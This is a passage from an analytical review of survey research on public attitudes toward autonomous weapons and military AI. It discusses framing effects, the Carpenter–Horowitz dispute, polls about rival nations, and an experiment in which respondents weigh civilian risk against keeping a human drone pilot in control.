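A more mundane possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. They would score high on benefits, risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI, and all of these did rise together. The same habit would hide part of any negative link between principled opposition and support. Researchers can guard against it by reversing some statements, but of the scales in the table above, only the hawkishness scale included a reversed statement. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which of their own explanations is right.

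### Which opinions are likely to last

The nine-country survey's questions about principle covered only objections to the weapon itself, not objections that depend on what it does, such as killing too many civilians. Horowitz and Maxey's four categories cover both kinds of objection, and they theorize that an opinion's category affects how stable it is.

In a 2020 draft, Horowitz and Maxey named four types of reasoning. They derived the types at that stage from morality and effectiveness, so the names only roughly fit the published scheme. The last two columns of the table illustrate what the theory implies.

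| Type | Moral conviction | Main concern | What an opponent might think | What might change the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | Strong | The weapon itself | No machine may choose whom to kill | Very little |
| Moral outcome | Strong | Results | It will kill more civilians | Proof that it spares civilians |
| Technology sceptic | Weak | The weapon itself | Machines with guns are unsettling | Perhaps getting used to them |
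| Operational outcome | Weak | Results | It will break down in battle | Proof that it works |

Supporters can belong to these types as well. Someone who favours autonomous weapons because they promise to spare civilians could turn against them after a single massacre. Strong feeling is a poor predictor of whether an opinion will last unless one also knows what the feeling is about. An opponent who is furious about civilian deaths may be easier to win over than one who calmly believes that killing is a human responsibility.

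Horowitz and Maxey tested the theory on two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, both completed before February 2020. They found that moral conviction was common and that opponents reasoned in different ways. Some people's attitudes depended on results, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians. If 55% of Americans in a poll are opposed, that figure therefore includes some people who could soon change their minds and others who probably never will.

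The weak coefficient for principled opposition in the nine-country results describes people who object to the weapon itself. It doesn't measure how many others object for moral reasons that depend on its consequences. To measure directly how stable these opinions are, researchers would have to interview the same people again after the weapons or the news about them had changed.

### Age, gender and education

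Men tend to favour military AI more than women do, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. In the first Ipsos poll, American men were about twice as likely as women to support autonomous weapons. In the nine-country survey, men rated the six uses only 0.10 points higher than women with similar beliefs did, and for the autonomous lethal system the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

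Part of the gender gap arises because women are less willing to give an opinion. The political science site Good Authority reports that in Carpenter's 2013 survey, both men and women were likely to oppose autonomous weapons, but women more often said they did not know what they thought. Women in the nine-country survey were also more likely than men to leave all six uses unrated. A poll that reports only the percentage in favour does not distinguish these undecided women from women who are opposed.

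In the nine countries, respondents with at least a master's degree were as favourable to military AI overall as people with less education, but rated the autonomous lethal system 0.14 points lower. Carpenter had also found that education and an interest in news and public affairs helped to predict opposition. Neither result fits the idea that opposition to these weapons comes from ignorance.

Ipsos found older people more opposed to autonomous weapons, whereas Jungherr and colleagues found them more supportive, even of the autonomous lethal system. Both findings can be true, because Ipsos compared old and young people overall, while Jungherr and colleagues compared people of different ages who held similar beliefs about AI and war. If older people see fewer benefits in AI, they could be less supportive as a group and still be more supportive than younger people who are equally doubtful about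 AI. The Ipsos finding is the relevant one for a government that wants to know how its older citizens will react.

### Differences between countries

Nationality is a weak predictor of an individual's opinion. Differences between the nine countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was between people in the same country. The British and Chinese averages differed by less than a point, while many people within each country were several points apart.

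The national differences that do exist follow optimism about AI more closely than military threat or hawkishness. China, Taiwan and Spain had the highest scores for perceived AI benefits and were also the most favourable to military AI, in the same order. Finland has a long border with Russia but was less supportive than Spain. Italians were the least hawkish of the nine publics, yet they rated the autonomous lethal system higher than the British did, who were the most hawkish after the Chinese. Within a country, more hawkish people tend to be more supportive, but hawkishness does not determine how countries rank.

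Fear of a particular rival still matters. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. In the United Kingdom and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States more. These effects are small, at 0.04 to 0.06 points of support for each point of trust. They come from an analysis that was not planned in advance, so they need confirming with new data.

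Estonia also borders Russia, and an article on the Estonian public by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner calls it a "techno-optimistic society". Both conditions might favour military AI. Yet Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022) quotes Wagner as concluding that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only "if they were controlled by a human at all times". He was describing a European Union study by Estonian, Austrian and Norwegian scientists. People may have been worried about the driving, the shooting or both, but constant human control is a stricter condition than the approval of each attack that most pollsters ask about.

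In Japan, opinion appears to depend heavily on how researchers ask. Ipsos found that few Japanese favoured autonomous weapons and many were undecided. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, instead gave randomly assigned groups descriptions of military operations and their outcomes. They expected people to be less willing to use autonomous weapons, but the results, collected by December 2022, leaned towards greater willingness. A public without firm views could easily produce both findings, since a concrete operation gives undecided people something to judge.

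### Stories about intelligent weapons

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) examined whether stories about autonomous weapons, such as those in films, influence what people think. YouGov surveyed just over 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. France and India replaced the researchers' original choices, China and Russia, where YouGov could not get legal approval.

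Bode and colleagues took four stories from a catalogue that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal compiled from about 300 mostly English-language works. In the "dominance" story, AI makes weapons smarter and more capable. In "uprising", a superhuman machine overthrows its makers. "Alienation" is about whether machines can learn to be human, and "gratification" is about machines as friends, guardians or servants.

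Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one respondents most often said had influenced their thinking. Uprising, the plot of the *Terminator* films, came second everywhere except Japan. In Japan, 34% of respondents said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. Most Japanese comments on military AI were negative, and some commenters rejected war altogether, so the country's many friendly fictional robots had evidently not made people there comfortable with armed ones.

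Indians were more positive. Several wrote that AI would help their army or save lives, which is consistent with the unusually high support Ipsos found in India. More than a quarter named particular works, mostly Indian films such as *Robot* and *Ra-One*. In some of these films, machines turn on people, so knowing such a story does not necessarily make someone an opponent.

When asked whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating military AI, 57% of Indian, 51% of American and 39% of French respondents said yes, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. These answers are weak evidence of influence because people are not good at knowing where their opinions came from. When the researchers asked for an explanation, 42% of American, 50% of Indian, 58% of French and 76% of Japanese respondents said they did not know. Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, and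 some of these were copied from websites or appeared to be AI-generated.

Bode and colleagues interpret what people wrote and make no claim about causes. A survey like this cannot rule out that people who already distrust machines are more likely to remember films in which machines rebel.

In their comments, respondents in all four countries, and Americans especially, raised worries that the *Terminator* story leaves out, about bad people using AI weapons and about the weapons malfunctioning. One American wrote, "One powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous." Americans in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll likewise worried more about the people using AI than about AI acting alone.

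## Experiments that change the wording or the context

Campaigners for a ban call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and their critics accuse them of using the *Terminator* films to frighten people. Both sides assume the name affects people's views. Researchers have tested that assumption, and also whether views change when people learn more about the weapons or about who else is building them.

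Political scientists use the word "framing" for three different kinds of change. A new name changes only what people call a weapon. New facts change the weapon being judged, for example when researchers stipulate that it protects soldiers better than any alternative. A new comparison changes the consequences of going without the weapon, for example when a rival army already has it. If a new name alone changed many minds, opposition would look like a product of publicity. But changing one's mind because a rival has the weapon can be as sensible as changing it because of new facts.

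### A new name

Carpenter's 2013 YouGov survey varied the names used for autonomous weapons and for the campaign against them. All 1,000 respondents read that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". She asked half of them how they felt about the trend towards using autonomous "robotic weapons" in war, and the other half about "lethal robots". Her next question concerned citizen groups that wanted a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. Respondents who had been asked about "robotic weapons" read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and those asked about "lethal robots" read about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

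Carpenter reported in the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to either answer. She concluded that campaigners were voicing existing public concern rather than creating it.

Her result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a difference of about six points, so she could easily have missed an effect of three or four. The test was also mild, because people who read about "robotic weapons" already knew that the weapons would choose their own targets, and "killer robots" appeared only in the campaign's name. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, add that "lethal" can be a neutral word, as in "a lethal dose".

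The average effect could also be close to zero because the name alarmed some people and amused others. Carpenter had wondered whether it might make the issue seem silly instead of frightening. The name may have more influence through the press. Campaigners told Carpenter they had chosen it mainly to attract journalists, and she thought it had worked. A survey experiment cannot measure the effect of years of extra news coverage.

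Answers to the second question also depended on what people thought of the campaigners. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) mentions opponents of the ban campaign who were not necessarily in favour of the weapons but said that only the military should make such decisions.

Young and Carpenter examined the influence of science fiction more directly in an article that they summarised for Good Authority in 2018. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had fictional robots fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared the labels again, using statistical controls. The work appears to be a fuller analysis of the 2013 survey, so it does not independently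 confirm the first result.

Neither the labels nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But many of the Americans Bode and colleagues surveyed a decade later believed popular culture had influenced their views. If they were right, the influence may build up over years of watching films and be too settled for a reminder to change.

Another possible reason the reminder had no effect is that most respondents were already picturing the Terminator, so a list of films added little. Horowitz has argued that a bare question about autonomous weapons brings that image to mind, which Millar and Moon call "Terminator Bias". But few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their answers, which suggests that it was not their main reason for objecting.

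Young and Carpenter found that respondents who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and that the difference was larger when the film questions came first. They did not assign people to watch the films, so some other trait of science-fiction fans could explain their greater opposition. They did randomise the order of the questions, which makes it more credible that reminding fans of the films increased their opposition. Still, this result comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find one that stands out by chance.

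### New facts

Horowitz ran two survey experiments in 2015 to test whether the opposition Carpenter had measured depended on circumstances. His participants were a convenience sample of Americans, not a representative one. All of them read a definition of autonomous weapons close to Carpenter's. One group then simply said whether they approved of the United States developing them.

In the first experiment, other groups answered the same question with two conditions attached. Participants read that autonomous weapons would be used either to protect American personnel on ships and bases or to attack, and that the weapons either would or would not be more effective than other options.

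This gave four scenarios, so Horowitz could compare, for example, two groups that both read about protecting troops but were told different things about effectiveness. A comparison with the group that read no scenario is harder to interpret, because purpose and performance change at once.

Without a scenario, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure, according to figures Carpenter quoted from the article in Duck of Minerva. Horowitz regarded this as a partial replication of Carpenter's survey, but support was 12 points higher than the 26% she had found. The difference could reflect the people he recruited, the question he asked, or both, since Carpenter had asked about using the weapons in war and Horowitz asked about developing them.

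Support rose significantly when Horowitz presented the weapons as more useful or necessary, but the size of the increase is less clear. A later review puts support at 61%, compared with 41%. These figures are hard to reconcile with those Carpenter quoted. She wrote that 38% were in favour without a scenario and that 50% were still opposed after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective, which would leave at most 50% in favour.

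Carpenter's own figure is also puzzling, because it is slightly higher than the 48% who opposed the weapons without a scenario. If both numbers are right, all the additional support must have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided. She may have been quoting the figure for one of the less favourable scenarios, but she accepted that the scenarios made respondents somewhat less averse to the weapons.

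Horowitz later described similar findings in a talk. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, he found that people were more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they read that the weapons were less effective than human forces. The detail about effectiveness doesn't match his 2015 experiments, in which no scenario made autonomous weapons worse than the alternatives. He may have been describing another study, or the reporter may have turned "no more effective" into "less effective".

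### Wording that stirs emotions or suggests a person

Millar and Moon object to scenarios like Horowitz's because they think people may respond to the mission and ignore the weapon. As an example, they ask whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons," a made-up device, to guard against terrorism. Someone who cares enough about terrorism could say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Similarly, a person who approves of autonomous weapons that protect troops may approve only of protecting troops.

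Millar and Moon make the same complaint about older polls on remote-controlled drones. After a 2012 survey on strikes against terrorist suspects, a *Washington Post* headline announced that the American public loved drones, but they argue that the public loved eliminating terrorist suspects rather than the drones themselves.

Millar and Moon also worry about anger. They describe a 1998 experiment in which Lerner and colleagues showed some participants a video of a bully beating up a teenager, and others a video of abstract shapes. Everyone then watched an unrelated case in which someone's carelessness had caused an injury. Those who had seen the bully wanted a harsher punishment for the careless person. A question that mentions terrorists or dying soldiers might similarly make respondents want revenge, and therefore approve of whatever weapon the question describes.

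A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that this matters much. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant effect on support in the United States, Brazil, Germany or China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did affect support. However, an aggressive state may anger people as much as terrorists do, so the experiment did not compare an infuriating enemy with a neutral one.

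Millar and Moon also warn against wording that makes a machine sound like a person. In an experiment by Kate Darling, participants watched a small bug-like robot and then had to crush it with a mallet. They hesitated longer if they had first heard a story about it, for example that it had a name and liked to play. Millar and Moon worry that describing a weapon as a guardian or protector could create sympathy for it in the same way. They admit that nobody had shown such an effect in surveys about weapons. A toy that someone is about to smash is also quite different from an armed drone, and people often say that equipment protects them, usually without feeling sympathy for it.

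To avoid these problems, Millar and Moon recommend describing the technology but not the mission, unless no other technology could carry it out. They consider Carpenter's survey well designed by that standard. They agree with her that Horowitz's scenarios were one-sided, but defend the version in which autonomous weapons outperform every alternative, because it describes something distinctive about these weapons.

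The objection that respondents are judging the mission rather than the weapon is weaker when researchers hold the mission constant and randomly assign them to read about either an autonomous or a remote-controlled weapon. Enthusiasm for the mission should then be about the same in both groups, so any difference in their answers is due to the weapon. Finding no difference would suggest that people care more about what a weapon is for than about who chooses its targets.

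### A new comparison

Pollsters have twice asked Americans whether they would change their minds if other countries were building AI weapons. Brookings asked 2,000 internet users on 19–21 August 2018, before most people had used capable AI. Gallup asked 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project from 25 April to 5 May 2025, and Vigers and Lall reported the results that September.

| | Brookings: no rival mentioned | Brookings: adversaries developing them | Vigers and Lall: no rival mentioned | Vigers and Lall: other nations develop them first |
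|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 30% | 45% | 39% | 53% |
| Against | 39% | 25% | 48% | 32% |
| Unsure or no answer | 32% | 30% | 13% | 15% |

The shifts are very similar, although Brookings asked about AI "for warfare" in general and Gallup asked about autonomous weapons. In the Gallup poll, the share strongly in favour also rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios.

Neither poll appears to have been a survey experiment. Brookings listed its two questions one after the other in a single questionnaire. The published accounts of the Gallup poll do not mention random assignment, and they describe Americans changing their opinions when asked to consider a rival, so the same people probably answered both questions, with the one about a rival second.

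The 14-point rise in the Gallup poll is hard to interpret because the same people answered both versions of the question. Someone who has just said no and then sees almost the same question with a rival added may guess that the rival is supposed to make a difference, which would exaggerate the effect. Other people dislike contradicting themselves and will repeat their first answer, which would hide part of the effect. Showing each version to a separate, randomly chosen group would have avoided both problems.

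Asking the same people twice does have the advantage of showing how many changed their answers. Opposition fell from 48% to 32%, so at least a third of the original opponents must have stopped objecting when they imagined another country going first. Their objection evidently depended on the circumstances. The 32% who remained opposed are a reason to doubt Horowitz's remark, in the talk at Colgate, that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries have the weapons.

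*AI on the Battlefield* reports a later survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, conducted after the public had become more familiar with AI. Telling some respondents that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased their support for the weapons, so the shifts in the two earlier polls were probably not caused only by asking twice.

The article concludes that concern for security can override opposition to these weapons. But support also rose when the countries developing them were allies, which fear cannot easily explain because an ally's weapons pose little threat. People may have taken an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons were acceptable or effective. They may also have assumed that enemies would soon build them too.

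Competition from other countries did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Campaigners who cite support for a treaty and officials who cite support for matching China may therefore be describing many of the same people.

Mentioning enemies made much less difference in ITIF's February 2026 poll, where about 70% accepted research on AI-controlled weapons with or without the mention. Perhaps most people who could be persuaded by a foreign threat already accepted the research.

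The order of questions may also affect what people compare an autonomous weapon with. In a 2007 survey, Moshkina and Arkin asked whether it was acceptable in various situations for a soldier to kill, then for a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and finally for an autonomous robot. Millar and Moon suspect that this order encouraged people to think of the autonomous robot as a kind of soldier. It may equally have drawn attention to what was missing at each step. Only an experiment that varied the order could settle this.

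In an earlier study, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2012) asked people about Predator drones, first with a remote operator and then without one. Participants mostly judged the remote-controlled version by its results, such as the safety of soldiers. Some of the same people rejected the autonomous version on principle, saying that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The comparison may have helped them notice this principle, which they had not needed for the first question. But only the first question's introduction mentioned pilots' safety, which could have produced part of the change.

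### The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz

Carpenter's main complaint in 2016 was that Horowitz had asked people to assume benefits that nobody had demonstrated. She compared his scenarios to the "ticking time bomb" in debates about torture, where respondents have to suppose that torture will work. More people approve on that assumption, but their answers are weak evidence of whether they approve of torture as it really is.

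She also cited work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on remote-controlled drones. Pollsters' questions had assumed that drone strikes were legal and effective, and both claims were disputed. When Kreps removed those assumptions, support fell, and it fell further when the questions allowed for civilian deaths. These results are good evidence that questions can inflate support by assuming a weapon's benefits, and they concern a weapon that was already in use.

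Horowitz replied that a question without context is not neutral either. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", opinions people make up because someone asked. In his view, a bare question captures an instinctive reaction, and an experiment can estimate how the public might respond once politicians and activists supply arguments.

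Carpenter preferred to let people supply their own context by asking them to explain their answers. Horowitz doubted this would solve the problem, because someone without a settled opinion may give different reasons on different days, and many people find moral intuitions hard to put into words.

In Carpenter's own test, a more alarming name did not sway many respondents, as it should have if most had made up their opinions on the spot. Her respondents also gave recognisable reasons for their views. Together with the effects of facts and rivals, this suggests that people can hold a new and poorly informed opinion and still be swayed more by reasons than by labels. To show that the opinions are unstable, as Horowitz suspected, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question again some weeks later.

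Horowitz also defended his favourable scenarios as a demanding test of the opposition. If support had stayed low even when the weapons protected troops and outperformed every alternative, that would have been strong evidence that people objected regardless of the circumstances. Because support rose, at least some of the opposition must have depended on the circumstances. The people who remained opposed are more likely to have objected regardless, although some may not have believed the scenario.

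Horowitz expected opposition to increase in scenarios where the weapons malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely, all of which Carpenter's respondents had feared. Researchers have since tested part of this prediction by stating error rates.

However, people do not always reject a weapon when they learn what harm it would do. Horowitz modelled his work on a study of nuclear weapons by Press, Sagan and Valentino, and a reader of Carpenter's post quoted one of that study's scenarios. In it, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory in Syria, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it.

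The two also disagreed about which reasons count as moral. Carpenter said that Horowitz had in effect asked people to switch off their consciences and think only about military advantage. She reported in Good Authority that few of the supporters in her own survey who hoped to save American lives also mentioned foreign civilians. Opponents more often appealed to ethical principles. Horowitz answered in the longer version of his reply, also in Duck of Minerva, that weighing costs and benefits can be a way to reach a moral judgment. The disagreement matters for the Martens Clause because Carpenter thinks only moral beliefs belong to the "public conscience".

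Horowitz has the better argument on this last point. A person who wants to protect soldiers because their lives matter is making a moral judgment, even if it is a partial one. But Carpenter is right that his experiment does not overturn her finding, since it shows that some people would accept autonomous weapons under favourable conditions, not that they accepted them in 2015.

A poll can provide context without favouring either side by presenting the best arguments from both. The University of Maryland did this in its poll on a treaty, using briefings that experts from each side had checked for accuracy and balance. However, the researchers did not report a comparison group that answered without the briefings, so the result does not show how much the arguments changed people's views.

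In *Breaking Bad* (2020), a later study of how scenario experiments affect the people who take part, Carpenter and colleagues found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes. The study did not concern autonomous weapons, which may be lawful in many uses. But if survey results influence views of these weapons in the same way, a widely reported poll showing that people accept them once a rival has them could itself increase acceptance.

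## Experiments that weigh machine control against civilian deaths

Carpenter also objected that Horowitz's scenarios left out the harm autonomous weapons might do. In Duck of Minerva, she noted that Rathbun and Stein had repeated the nuclear-weapons study by Press, Sagan and Valentino with added questions about harm to enemy civilians. They found that people's willingness to use the weapon depended greatly on how many civilians it would affect. Carpenter wrote that nobody could know how a similar addition would have changed Horowitz's results.

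Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka focused their June 2022 experiment on the danger to civilians when a commander chooses between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone. They also tested two other common objections to autonomous weapons: that nobody would be accountable for their mistakes and that they violate human dignity.

### The choice between two drones

The 999 participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* read that their country had joined a United Nations-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. An airstrike on the insurgents' village camp would keep UN troops out of danger whichever drone the commander chose, so protecting soldiers was no reason to prefer the autonomous one.

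The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group read nothing more. The other four read how often each drone had put civilians at risk of misidentification in previous operations. Two of these four read that the drones were equally risky, and one of those two also read about accountable officers. A third read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier than the autonomous one, and the fourth read that it was much riskier.

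The researchers kept the stated risks low because participants might have rejected any strike likely to kill civilians. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | People in group | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
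| No figures | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers are accountable | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

The counts are calculated from the group sizes and the odds ratios in the article. Among people who saw no figures, 16 chose the autonomous drone and 200 did not, so the odds were 0.08. Among those who read that the risks were equal, the odds were 2.011 times as high, at 0.161, or 28 people to 174. When the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier, the odds were 10.24 times as high again, at 1.65. When it was much riskier, they were higher by a further factor of 1.241, at 2.04. Starting from the rounded figure of 7% instead of the group sizes gives slightly lower shares of 13%, 61% and 66%.

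The rise from 7% to 14% amounts to about a dozen people, and it is no longer statistically significant when the researchers weight the sample to resemble the American population or leave out participants who could not recall the stated risk. The jump to 62% is far too large to be due to chance.

When both drones were equally dangerous to civilians, choosing the human pilot put no one at greater risk, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the choice. The 86% who chose the pilot in that group may therefore include many who had only a weak preference. In the groups where the remote-controlled drone was riskier, choosing the pilot meant accepting more danger to the villagers, so those groups are better evidence of how strongly people felt.

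Because the researchers formed the groups at random, the differences between them give a rough idea of how much added risk to civilians people would accept to keep a human in control. About 14% preferred the autonomous drone even when it was no safer. Another 48% would have kept the pilot when the risk to civilians was equal, but not when the pilot made it somewhat higher. About a third kept the pilot even when the risk was much higher.

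That leaves only about 5% who would have accepted a somewhat higher risk but not a much higher one, and this difference could be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the true effect of the larger safety advantage could range from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 14. Two levels of risk are also too few to estimate how many additional civilian deaths the average person would tolerate to keep a pilot in charge.

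### What people assume about error rates

Participants who read no figures had to guess how accurate the drones were. The researchers therefore gave the same scenario, without figures, to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentifying targets. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

These guesses help explain why so few people chose the autonomous drone. Each additional percentage point in its favour was associated with 1.036 times the odds of choosing it. The two average guesses were 18 points apart, which compounds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, so someone who thought the drones equally accurate would have nearly twice the odds of choosing the autonomous one as someone with average beliefs. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds. The two results come from different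 people and methods, so their agreement is some evidence that the doubling was real, even though it was fragile.

Even so, doubling such small odds changes few choices. Most people who thought the drones equally risky still wanted the pilot, both in this survey and in the main experiment. The belief that machines make more mistakes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the initial aversion, unless many participants disbelieved the figures.

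This is compatible with the large effect of accuracy in the other groups, because a reason can outweigh a preference without having caused it. A customer might like a particular pharmacy for reasons unrelated to price and still switch to one that is 10% cheaper. The researchers warn that the shift towards the autonomous drone does not prove that fear of accidents was the main cause of people's reluctance. They still regard it as one of the major causes, partly because most people who chose the pilot without seeing any figures mentioned accuracy when asked to explain their choice.

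Both average guesses were far above the one in eight that had guided the researchers, so participants who read any figures probably learned that both drones were more precise than they had supposed. This makes the effect of "equal risk" harder to interpret, since some participants may have moved towards the autonomous drone because its risk now seemed tolerable rather than because it matched the pilot's.

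People had some reason in 2022 to expect the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. In several incidents mentioned in the article, the highly automated Patriot missile defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. But a machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. The experiment shows how people choose once they have an answer to the factual question of which drone is more accurate, though that answer may change.

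No group read about an autonomous drone that was less accurate than the remote-controlled one, so the experiment did little to test Horowitz's prediction that opposition would rise for worse-performing weapons. Only 7% chose the autonomous drone to begin with, so such a scenario could hardly have lowered the share much further. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to ask how strongly people object as well as which drone they prefer.

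### Why a third still choose the pilot

The people who kept the pilot when the remote-controlled drone was riskier are the clearest example of algorithm aversion in research on weapons, though some may have had good reasons that a misidentification rate does not reflect.

One participant thought a pilot "can make the moral choice not to fire". A pilot might correctly identify a fighter and then see him throw down his rifle, or notice children running towards the fighter. The machine's advantage in telling fighters from civilians would not help if it lacked the judgment to hold fire. Several people thought a computer could not have compassion.

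Another participant expected the remote-controlled drone to be less likely to "perform unexpected actions". This worry is about how a machine fails rather than how often. A pilot who makes a terrible mistake may notice it and stop, while an algorithm can repeat the same mistake for a long time because it does not understand the situation. Two drones with the same average error rate could still differ in the worst thing they might do, and cautious people may care more about that.

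These comments come from participants who had seen no error rates. The article does not quote the third who chose the pilot despite the error rates, so it is uncertain how many of them reasoned the same way.

Others may not have believed the figures. Reading in a questionnaire that previous operations went better may not change the minds of people who expect an autonomous drone to be wrong more than half the time. They might also have suspected that the figures came from open desert, where insurgents are easier to distinguish from civilians than in a village. People who doubted the figures for either reason were trying to protect civilians but reached a different conclusion about how to do it.

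Inattention probably explains some of the refusals too, because the main analysis included people who could not remember the stated risk. But the large shift towards the autonomous drone also appeared when the researchers left those people out.

The small difference between the 62% and the 67% is some evidence that the remaining participants objected on principle to a machine deciding whom to kill. If they had been weighing accuracy against a human presence, a much larger safety advantage should have persuaded more of them. But it would also have failed to persuade participants who thought the figures were invented. Researchers could separate these two groups by asking each participant, after the choice, how accurate they believed the drones to be.

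### Promising that officers will answer for mistakes

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern responsibility, so the researchers tested whether a promise of accountability would reassure people. One of the two equal-risk groups read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. In that group, 16% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of those who read only that the risks were equal.

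The difference could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 10. The researchers repeated the comparison with larger groups in a supplementary survey of 1,037 Americans and again found no effect.

The supplementary survey also suggests that the promise did not change respondents' choices because it did not change their views on accountability. Asked to compare the two drones, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous one, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. Respondents who had read about the accountable officers were just as likely to say so as those who had not.

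The wording of the promise may be at fault. It covered only unlawful killing, but the philosophers' responsibility gap concerns deaths that nobody could have foreseen, which may be lawful. The promise also applied to both drones, and people may have assumed even without it that officers answer for air strikes.

The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about responsibility. Doubts about accountability also did not predict which drone people chose, with odds ratios almost exactly 1 (0.991 for legal accountability and 0.979 for moral responsibility). This result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on whether anyone found the promise convincing.

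Only 8 of the 216 participants who had seen no error rates mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice of drone. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 54% of opponents ticked a statement that the weapons would be unaccountable. People evidently recognise the concern when they see it on a list, but seldom think of it first.

Responsibility could also matter more to someone deciding whether an army should own such weapons at all, or reading about a strike that has already killed the wrong people, than to someone choosing a drone for a single strike. It might also matter more in a close decision. The researchers tested the promise only when the risks were equal, a case in which most people already chose the pilot. They did not test it when the autonomous drone was safer and a third of people still did not choose it.

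### Dignity

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if they never made a mistake. Its supporters argue that a machine treats the people it kills as data points because it cannot understand what a human life is worth. A soldier might reconsider at the last moment, but a person targeted by a program has nobody to appeal to. Critics answer that the victim may not care whether a human or a machine made the choice, and that soldiers often kill without such reflection.

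A month after the main experiment, 836 of the 999 participants answered further questions. They said how much they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a government considering a machine to carry out executions autonomously, and said whether using the machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score for concern about dignity.

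People who scored higher on the three questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The questions measure rather different things. Someone who thinks terrorists deserve dignity has no obvious reason to prefer one drone to the other. The statement that only humans should kill humans nearly restates the choice, so it should predict which drone people picked. Even with that statement included in the score, the link disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

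The link was also not statistically significant in the groups where the remote-controlled drone was riskier. The researchers infer that people set concerns about dignity aside once civilian lives were at stake. That is plausible, but each of those groups started with fewer than 210 people, and some did not return for the second survey, so a weak link could easily have gone undetected.

If the third of participants who kept the pilot had mainly objected on principle, their scores should have stood out, because one of the questions was about that principle. The scores had no clear link to keeping the pilot, which suggests that disbelief or other practical worries also influenced their decision.

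The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity more directly, and 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. Yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a remote pilot to. People who thought the program less ethical were more likely to choose the pilot, but those who thought it less dignified were not. In the main experiment, nobody used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice.

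Many people therefore seem to have a different moral objection from the one philosophers have written most about. They talk more about compassion and who should do the killing than about what the victim is owed. The comparison may also understate concern about dignity. People may find a missile fired by a pilot on another continent undignified too, in which case "no difference" means that both drones are bad. They might have answered differently if asked to compare the autonomous drone with a soldier on the ground.

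The researchers also analysed eight perceived differences between the drones together. People were more likely to choose the autonomous drone if they thought it less likely to misidentify targets, more likely to accomplish the mission or more ethical. The researchers detected no effect from cost, dignity, either kind of responsibility, or the prospect that leaders would feel less restrained about using force in future. The analysis covered only about 160 people, too few to separate eight overlapping beliefs with much confidence.

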